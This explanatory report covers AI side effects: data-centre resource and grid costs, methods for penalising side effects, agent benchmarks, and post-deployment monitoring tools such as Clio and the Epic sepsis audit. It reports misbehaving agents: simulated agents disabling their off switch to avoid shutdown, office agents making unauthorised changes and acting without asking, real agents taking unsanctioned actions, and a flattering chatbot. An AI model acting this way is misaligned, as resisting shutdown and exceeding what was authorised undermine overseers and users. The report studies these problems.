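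Other published estimates of water use are far higher than Google's. Elsworth and colleagues cite an estimate by Li and others of 10–50 millilitres per response for GPT-3, an older model, and a figure of 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral's figure, which is over 170 times Google's, comes from a life-cycle assessment, a method that aims to include effects further up the supply chain. Because the models, the cooling and what each estimate counts all differ, we can't tell from these figures which company's service uses more water.

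Saving water can also increase energy use. Google uses evaporative cooling because it needs less electricity, but plans to rely on air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. That is probably the right choice, because a litre of water matters more in a dry area than in a wet one. A worldwide average of water use per prompt doesn't account for this difference.

Air pollution is just as local. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years, so some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. To supply power reliably, an on-site plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand.

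Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. How much illness they cause depends on their pollution controls, the weather and the number of people living nearby, so it can't be calculated from national capacity alone. Demand for power can also cause pollution far from any data centre. The Trump administration has pushed to delay closing coal plants to meet that demand, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

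The IEA projects that global emissions associated with data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

Hardware waste has had less attention than electricity. The world's stock of servers with AI chips has grown 18-fold since 2020, Asianet Newsable reports, and all of it will eventually wear out or become obsolete. Spencer and Singh find that leading chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year. If so, a four-year-old chip does about a third as much work per watt as a new one, which gives operators a reason to discard machines that still work. Early replacement saves electricity but requires more manufacturing and creates more scrap. None of the per-task energy estimates in Bahi's database include manufacturing. Manufacturing, together with direct emissions from Google's sites, makes up about 30% of Google's carbon figure.

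### Grids and household bills

Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they are clustered. They account for as much as 20–30% of demand in some of the cities and regions that host them, according to Spencer and Singh. According to the IEA, a large AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the biggest under construction as much as 2 million. In Alberta, Canada, requests for grid connections reached 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW, about 5 GW above the current national peak (IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*).

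People often assume that such demand must raise everyone's bills. The IEA's answer is that it depends on how much spare capacity a system has. Suppose a region's power lines cost $100 million a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so that each megawatt-hour carries a charge of $10. A data centre then arrives and everyone pays the same rate:

| What happens | Cost of lines | Total use | Charge per megawatt-hour |
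|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100m | 10 TWh | $10.00 |
| It uses 2 TWh and spare lines suffice | $100m | 12 TWh | $8.33 |
| It uses 2 TWh and needs new lines | $150m | 12 TWh | $12.50 |
| The region builds the lines but it uses only 0.5 TWh | $150m | 10.5 TWh | $14.29 |

These numbers are invented, but the last row describes a real risk. Data centres fill with servers gradually, and their owners often ask at first for a bigger connection than they need. If the project shrinks, other customers pay for lines that carry little power. A regulator could prevent this by charging the data centre for the lines built for it, whether or not it uses them. In the example, households would then pay no more than $10. The cost of new power stations raises the same problem, and the IEA suggests special tariffs to share both kinds of cost fairly.

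### Does AI save more than it uses?

Companies and governments often answer these concerns by pointing to the energy that AI can save elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that data centres are projected to use in 2030. If all the saved energy would have come from natural gas, this would avoid roughly 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about twice the projected emissions of data centres in 2035. The reduction would be larger if the energy would have come from coal, and almost zero if it would have come from solar power.

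The estimate holds only "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome", and the barriers are large. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Policies that open up electricity data, which such software needs, cover only 10% of the world's consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reform of the systems around it. Most of the savings are still hypothetical, although AI is already adding to energy demand.

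Rebound could also cancel out the savings. A factory that spends less on energy can cut its prices, sell more, and so use more energy. In a separate calculation, the IEA finds that economic growth driven by AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that the net effect could be either a rise or a fall in energy demand.

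It also matters which application saves the energy. A program that tunes a furnace would save the same fuel if nobody had ever built a video generator, so its savings are a poor argument for the data centres that serve chatbots and video. A fair comparison would set the energy each application saves against the energy that same application uses.

### What operators have to disclose

The European Union requires more reporting from data centres than most governments do. Under rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power every year. The EU's public database gives only aggregate figures, so residents can't use it to look up a nearby data centre. The rules also don't require operators to report AI separately from other computing.

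The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, with an exemption for many open-source models. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing power used. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. The Act doesn't require them to document the energy used per answer or per completed task, so a regulator could have a model's documentation and still not know how much energy its daily use consumes.

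Voluntary disclosure fills little of the gap. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI have published per-query figures, and Mistral's cover emissions and water but not energy. No provider has published measurements for its leading video or agent systems. Grid planners need to know how companies will divide their planned capacity between training, chat, video and agents more than they need another estimate for a single prompt. Spencer and Singh note that none of the companies with per-query figures has explained this division.

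## Can a system be designed to avoid side effects?

Researchers have tried to build systems that cause fewer side effects, including ones the designers didn't anticipate. Some methods penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. Others let it do its task slightly worse in order to do less harm. Both approaches have worked in simulations where the damage is quick and visible, but there is little evidence that they work for slow effects on people. The software agents now in use still make changes that nobody asked for.

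### Penalising change

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Its designer could forbid it to break vases, but would then have to think of the lamp, the cat and everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for change from the reward that the robot earns at each step:

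total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer uses for comparison, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and it will still do so if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the broken eggs. Walking round the vase takes only a little extra time, so a moderate β is enough to save it.

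A simple choice for d is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking another 99 costs nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

d = (1/n) × the sum, over all n states s, of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Suppose a vase can be on the table, on the shelf, on the floor or in pieces. While the vase is whole, the robot can bring about all four states. Once the vase is in pieces, the robot can no longer bring about the other three, so d = 3/4. Moving the vase to the shelf gives d = 0, because the robot can move it back.

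Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated grid worlds. The shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent took that path with the simple measure, but with relative reachability it took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started work, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt to avoid the penalty, although this did not help it reach the goal.

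The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline fails in a different test, where a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent collected its points, put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

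Krakovna and colleagues favour a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. Under this baseline, the agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, at the same time as the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | What the agent did with the sushi | What it did with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took it from the customer | Saved it |
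| Inaction | Left it alone | Saved it, then let it break |
| Stepwise inaction | Left it alone | Saved it |

These results are for a version of relative reachability that also penalises changes that take time to reverse. If the penalty covers only irreversible changes, the agent is not penalised for lifting the vase and has no reason to put it back, even under the plain inaction baseline.

The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can miss delayed damage. A vase placed on a moving belt doesn't break until it reaches the end, so the designer has to simulate what would happen later, both with the action and without it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator of their tiny worlds, which no real deployer has. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. On a winding road, a car that does nothing for a moment will crash and spill its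 passenger's coffee, so a self-driving car could spill the coffee without penalty. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to know enough about driving to choose it.

### Keeping other goals within reach

A robot that spills paint in a factory makes every task that needs a clean floor harder. One of those tasks may be something that the designer wanted but forgot to specify. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build on this idea with *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of extra goals:

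- Penalty(a) = the sum, over all extra goals i, of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|
- AUP reward = task reward − λ × Penalty(a) / (the sum of all Qᵢ(nothing))

Here Qᵢ(a) is the expected total score on goal i if the agent takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent could score 10 and 6 on two extra goals after doing nothing, but 4 and 7 after pushing a crate into a corner. The scores change by 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7. Dividing by 16, the sum of the scores after doing nothing, gives 0.44. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent loses about 0.29 points for pushing the crate.

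The second goal adds to the penalty, even though the agent became better at it, because an agent that is about to be shut down can improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling its off switch. In the tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and counting gains as well prevented this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

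AUP with a stepwise baseline passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, which included leaving a crate movable, not bumping into a person and accepting shutdown. An ordinary agent failed three of them. AUP's extra goals were random and none described what the designers cared about, but in one analysis five were enough to prevent the side effect.

### A bigger game

The worlds in these tests have a few dozen possible states. *SafeLife*, a game that researchers built to test side effects, has billions. Its grid contains living cells that spread and die by fixed rules, and the agent earns points for building some patterns or destroying others. Green cells don't affect the score, so any disturbance to them counts as a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, called avoiding such effects "a large and unsolved problem".

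*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single extra goal, which a program generated from the agent's random wandering. It compared the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Points, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
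| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Destroy red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty raised the score by guiding the agents' learning. It could only have hurt an agent that already had the best possible plan, but agents in training seldom find that plan. The results are uneven, and the researchers tested each agent in the same worlds where they had trained it.

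They also tried a cruder penalty based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It prevented more damage than AUP in two of the three tasks without random new cells. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, because it couldn't control much of the change.

The strength of the penalty is hard to get right. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving altogether, which avoided side effects but made the agent useless.

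### A limit on the loss

To set the penalty's weight, β, somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a dirty rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, avoid this comparison by putting the main task first. The system works out the best result it could achieve on the task, and the user states how much worse a result is acceptable, an amount known as the *slack*. Among the plans within that limit, the system picks the one that does the least harm.

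For a car journey, let T(p) be the time that plan p takes, T* the fastest possible time, δ the slack, and N(p) the harm from side effects. The rule is then:

choose the plan p with the lowest N(p), provided that T(p) ≤ T* + δ

Suppose the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the passenger accepts a slack of 5 minutes, so any route of up to 15 minutes is acceptable. Here are three made-up routes on a wet day:

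| Route | Minutes | Pedestrians splashed | Within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Side streets | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| Ring road | 18 | 0 | No |

The car takes the side streets. With a slack of 3 minutes it would take the main road, and with 8 it would take the ring road and splash nobody. Saisubramanian and colleagues also explain how to find the smallest slack that avoids all harm. The system solves the problem once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and the difference in travel time is the slack it needs (18 − 10 = 8 minutes). If it finds no route the second time, the harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose a limit.

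A penalty could also make the car take the side streets, if it counted each splashed pedestrian as between 0.8 and 4 minutes of extra travel time. But most passengers would find it easier to say "no more than five minutes late" than to decide how many minutes a splashed pedestrian should count as.

The method's inventors acknowledge that it will use up all the slack for a trivial gain. If a fourth route took 15 minutes and splashed 0.99 pedestrians on average, the car would take it instead of the side streets. The method is also unsuitable for dangerous side effects, because it puts the task first.

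In Saisubramanian and colleagues' simulations, when the system could avoid side effects completely, the slack it needed was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to teams of agents whose actions interact.

The same idea can apply to software without a body. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they in effect used a slack of zero, since readers gave up nothing they had said they wanted.

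### Learning what people mind

The slack method needs to know N, the harm that each plan does, and a newly released system usually doesn't. Saisubramanian and colleagues let it learn from people:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects single actions | It is hard to judge an action out of context |
| Correction | Watches the system, stops it and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
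| Demonstration | Performs the whole task a few times | It covers only the situations that came up |

The system treats accepted actions as harmless and gives rejected ones a fixed penalty. When it learns from demonstrations, it labels its own plan as harmful wherever the person did something else. This is often wrong, because there may be several good ways to do a task. A statistical model then extends these judgements to situations that nobody has assessed, and the system replans within the slack.

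Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the feedback in a simulated version of the puddle case. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Approval greatly reduced harm after 500 questions if the judge rejected every splash, but if the judge rejected only splashes that hit pedestrians, the car did not learn to avoid the milder ones. Even a large number of demonstrations did not always minimise the harm. Some tests used 7,000 questions, far more than a real passenger would answer.

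How well feedback works also depends on what the system can perceive. In another test, the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of the world and left only its speed. The car then learned less well because it couldn't tell the places where driving fast was harmful from those where it wasn't.

When a system can't learn, people can sometimes change its surroundings instead. A householder can roll up a rug before a robot pushes a box across it. Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. This helps only where the user controls the surroundings, which a pedestrian on a public road does not.

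In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian describes a survey of people recruited online, with 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the walls and 183 about a self-driving car that brakes sharply or drives fast over potholes. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were willing to help the system improve and generally willing to accept worse performance, such as a longer route, especially from the car.

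These answers are encouraging for the slack method, but they are about hypothetical products, and in each case the user is the one harmed. A passenger who accepts a five-minute delay for a smoother ride might not accept the same delay to keep strangers dry.

### Agents with access to email and files

Language models can now act as agents that send messages, edit files and change calendars, so side effects have become an everyday software problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often such agents do more than the user asked. It gave 11 models 201 harmless office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the request authorised, apart from minor bookkeeping. Any other change counted as a side effect:

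side effects = changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

An agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also add a comment to an internal ticket about the same outage. In tests, agents made unauthorised changes such as this in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The models were told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of them. The benchmark automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as achieved, which inflates the 12.8% figure. Among successful runs with a clear request, the rate was 4.1%. That is a fairer estimate of how often a task that looks well done includes a side effect, and it is still high for an assistant that handles dozens of requests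 a day.

Side effects also varied more between models than success did. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved about 88% of the goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that developers can reduce side effects considerably without making an agent less useful. However, the benchmark counts unauthorised changes rather than harm, and many of the extra changes may have been trivial. Several of the models already had successors when the paper appeared.

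Designers can limit side effects by making an agent ask before it does anything it can't undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse. Sending a message to an outsider belongs in the last class even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. *POLAR* (2026) instead gives each action a score. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one whose effects can only be partly compensated for loses part of it, and one that permanently uses something up scores zero.

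Undoing an action can itself cause a side effect. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work. This is the problem with the starting-state baseline again, since the file matched its starting state even though the colleague had lost work. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's changes if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

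Asking for permission also takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that the software would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. People who see that many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

Training an agent to ask for confirmation before risky actions doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that small models learned to ask when using the tools they had trained on. But a model that had not seen labels describing each tool's effects associated the habit with the tools' names and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken a wrong step, a better model can't make that step easier to reverse, and only better tools can, for instance by including an undo function. A better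 model may still take fewer wrong steps.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had taken unsanctioned actions on other organisations' real systems. Some of those agents were taking security tests, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

### Does the designer still have to know what matters?

All these methods are meant to protect things the designer overlooked. The main objection is that they need some account of which changes matter, and side effects happen because that account was missing.

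The objection is weak when the operator already knows about a side effect. The owner of a data centre, for example, can measure its electricity use today. The owner could set a slack on answer quality and send each question to the smallest model that stays within it. In such cases, the operator only needs to decide to accept the loss.

Turner and colleagues' use of random goals is the best way to address side effects that nobody has foreseen. Their agents were not told that crates or people mattered, but they avoided both because the damage would have interfered with many goals at once. A designer can therefore protect equipment or files without listing everything that people value about them.

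A penalty based on an agent's own options covers only damage that changes what the agent itself can do. If a car splashes someone, their coat dries and the car can still drive anywhere, so the penalty would be very small. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) propose rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, but this has the same limitation unless those tasks include other people's. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, argues that a system has to take effects on others into account explicitly. That seems right, but somebody then has to specify who the others are and what they want, which is much of what the designer didn't know in the first place.

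Even the measures that look neutral involve value judgements. Relative reachability gives every possible state equal weight, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states far more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The classes in *Can You Undo It?* also depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 of the ratings matched the originals.

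Turner and colleagues describe work by Shah and others in which an agent gains some of the missing knowledge by inferring people's preferences from the state of a room. If fragile vases are still intact, people must have taken care to avoid them, and the agent should too. But this method uses the starting state as its baseline, so Krakovna and colleagues expect it to interfere with changes that other people make.

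Human feedback can supply more, provided that the person giving it can see the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that a side effect appears immediately after the action that causes it. This is true of a splash, but not of the worst harms from feeds, chatbots and decision aids. Someone who watched a doctor use detection software for an afternoon couldn't tell whether the doctor's own skill was declining. Users may also approve of what harms them, as some probably did when they gave a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up. A designer can't set a sensible penalty or slack for effects like these until somebody has measured how weeks or months of use affect people.

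## How can outcomes be tracked once a system is in use?

*Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system and its effects after release, including how months of use affect people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the practice in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little agreement on how to do it.

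They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in the spring of 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 from across the AI industry and research. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by topic. The result is a record of what practitioners find difficult, and it doesn't test any monitoring method. It divides monitoring into six categories:

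| Category | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A medical aid starts to miss growths |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | A chatbot goes offline at busy times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | An assistant flatters its users |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A prompt gets round the safeguards |
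| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | A hiring tool breaks discrimination law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | A feed makes millions of people angrier |

Most side effects belong under human factors or large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. They also limited their report to measurements of a system and the components it interacts with directly, leaving out social indicators and economic trends. That kept the work manageable, but the large-scale category therefore covers features of a system that might affect society, not the state of society itself.

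Validated methods are scarce in every category. Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and were often unsure what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Some blamed weak incentives, since customers may not pay for monitoring and a company gains little by reporting its own incidents.

### Deciding what to look for

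Participants also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are plentiful, like looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. For example, companies tend to monitor clicks and response times because they have plenty of data on them.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend starting with the people who will use the system or be affected by it. Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank job applicants. Its staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether recruiters will lose skills by relying on it, and whether frontline workers will take the blame for its mistakes. They can't answer these questions by measuring how accurate the rankings are. The software could also change who gets hired by putting some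 applications first, because busy recruiters may not read to the end of the list. The railway is only an illustration, so it doesn't show whether this kind of preparation leads to better decisions.

### Logs and drift

The easiest data to collect is the system's own *log*, an automatic record of its inputs and outputs, with the time of each. Engineers use logs to look for *drift*, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. They choose a baseline period when the system worked acceptably, compare each new period with it, and investigate if the difference exceeds a set limit.

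One simple measure of the gap is D = ½ × the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the share of inputs of type i in the baseline period and qᵢ is the share now. Here are made-up figures for an insurance company's chatbot:

| Topic of question | Baseline | This month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Car claims | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Flood damage | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

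D is half of 0.30, or 0.15, so 15% of this month's questions would have to change topic to restore the old mix. If the limit is 0.10, the engineers get an alert.

The alert shows that customers are asking different questions, perhaps after a storm, but not whether the answers have become worse. Judging that requires knowing the right answers, and Dolin and others, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that such information is often late, expensive or unavailable. The answers can also become wrong without an alert. If the insurer changes its flood cover and nobody updates the chatbot, its answers will be out of date, but the mix of questions may stay the same.

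A more basic weakness of drift detection is that it only finds departures from a baseline, so it misses any harm that was already present in the baseline period. The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost could have passed every such check, because its cost forecasts were accurate all along.

### Reading conversations in bulk

Chatbot logs contain far more information than a count of topics, but they are private, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, built a tool called Clio to analyse them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

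1. A language model notes selected features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups the conversations that are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or user accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information.
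5. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts explore them on a map.

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large company could afford to run Clio continuously. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own tool, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges Clio's privacy protection with attempts to extract private information from its output.

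Clio's main advantage is that analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. It found a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations together were coordinated abuse. It also found that Anthropic's safety filters had been flagging harmless discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

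The published cases mostly involve misuse and faulty filters, but the method could also detect some side effects. A company could have a model rate how readily its assistant agrees with users and compare the ratings before and after each update. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, it might have noticed GPT-4o's flattery soon after the release began.

But Clio analyses only conversations. If a user follows Claude's advice and leaves a partner, Clio has no record of whether that was a good decision. It also can't establish what a user really intended, and it isn't designed to find rare events. One person in crisis would be grouped with many other users, or placed in a group so small that Clio discards it. The minimum group size that protects privacy therefore hides some of the most serious cases. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops this minimum and the final privacy check, and a few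 authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The published results also exclude business customers, so they reveal little about the effects of AI at work.

### Incident databases

Incident databases start from the harm instead. The OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run databases similar to the AI Incident Database that Hoffmann used.

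A case usually reaches one of these databases only after somebody notices the harm, suspects that an AI system was involved and makes the story public. The database's editors then decide whether it qualifies under their own criteria, which differ between databases, and "AI incident" has no settled definition. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

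A single well-documented incident can prove that a type of harm is possible and warn other companies about it. Incident databases are much less useful for measuring how common a harm is, because they don't record how often people use each system without trouble. Suppose reports of harm from chatbots double from 100 to 200 in a year when chatbot use triples. Reports per use have fallen by a third, but that might only mean that journalists covered a smaller share of incidents.

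Gradual harms are the hardest to record. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and others, who ask how a database can capture harm spread over thousands of people when it may be unobservable in any one of them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, for example, users of a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one. Nobody would report such a small difference as an incident, but it could matter a lot if it affected 100 million people.

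### Surveys and panels

To find effects like this, researchers have to ask people who haven't complained. The usual pop-up survey does this poorly because most people ignore it and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Suppose an app has 100 unhappy users and 900 contented ones, and 50 people from each group respond. Half of the respondents will be unhappy, compared with 10% of all users.

Surveying a random sample, with reminders for people who don't reply, reduces this problem. A *panel* questions the same people repeatedly, which shows how each of them has changed. Panels are slow, and their results become misleading if the people who drop out differ from those who stay.

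A survey's reliability also depends on who answers it. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) criticise estimates of the financial return on AI that rely on surveys of executives, whose answers may reflect what they expect or what they want others to believe. Users can also be mistaken, since they may not notice their own skills fading.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore study both what people say and what they do. In their example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators choose relevant behaviour they can observe, such as whether teachers still review material themselves, and keep tracking it after the chatbot is in use. They use this method to find what Schwartz and colleagues call *secondary effects*, the changes in everyday life that a model's outputs produce. The method requires large and varied groups of people over a long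 period, and the researchers acknowledge that many organisations couldn't manage this alone.

### Audits from outside

Outsiders can also study a system without its owner's help. The studies of YouTube and TikTok used automated accounts, and the Twitter study used a browser extension to collect volunteers' feeds. Researchers can make two test accounts identical except for one feature and compare what each receives. But test accounts can reveal only what a system shows people, not how it affects their feelings, work or friendships. Volunteers are real users who can also answer questions, but people who agree to share their data may differ from other users.

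People who agree to share their chatbot conversations may not be typical users. WildChat is a public collection of about a million such conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues compared it with Claude's traffic, coding was popular in both, but WildChat contained many requests for help writing prompts for image generators. Another public collection, LMSYS, had more conversations in which people were testing what a model could do. Anyone who studied only the public collections would get a distorted picture of how people use Claude.

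Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside auditors may lack access to essential data, while inside auditors may have a conflict of interest. They propose that independent experts examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as what the system does, partly by interviewing everyone from managers to the people the system affects. They tested this approach on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The results were promising but preliminary, and the method works only if the organisation cooperates.

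### Linking use to other records

The most direct evidence of outcomes is often in records that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as hospital files, payrolls or exam results. To use these records, researchers need to know who used a system and when, match those people to their records, and compare their outcomes with those of similar people who didn't use it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital algorithm in a similar way, by matching each patient's risk score to later medical records.

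If privacy rules out matching individuals, researchers can match regions or industries, but this is less reliable. Even if unemployment rises most in the regions that use AI most, the people who lost their jobs may have had nothing to do with AI.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that monitoring of health care AI should ideally extend to patients' health, but that separate data stores may prevent this. They also consider user complaints unlikely to be enough on their own, even though most of the team work for Google, which sells such systems.

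### The sepsis alarm

A hospital can check a developer's claims by comparing the system's predictions with its own patients' records. Epic, an American maker of medical records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. More than half of US hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

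Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Epic's documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

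At the hospital's chosen alarm level, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly stayed silent for 83% of the other hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, so these rates imply roughly the following numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 840 | 6,100 |
| No alarm | 1,710 | 29,800 |

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, so staff handled about seven false alarms for each correct one. The missed cases are a failure of the model's main task, but the time staff lose to false alarms is a side effect.

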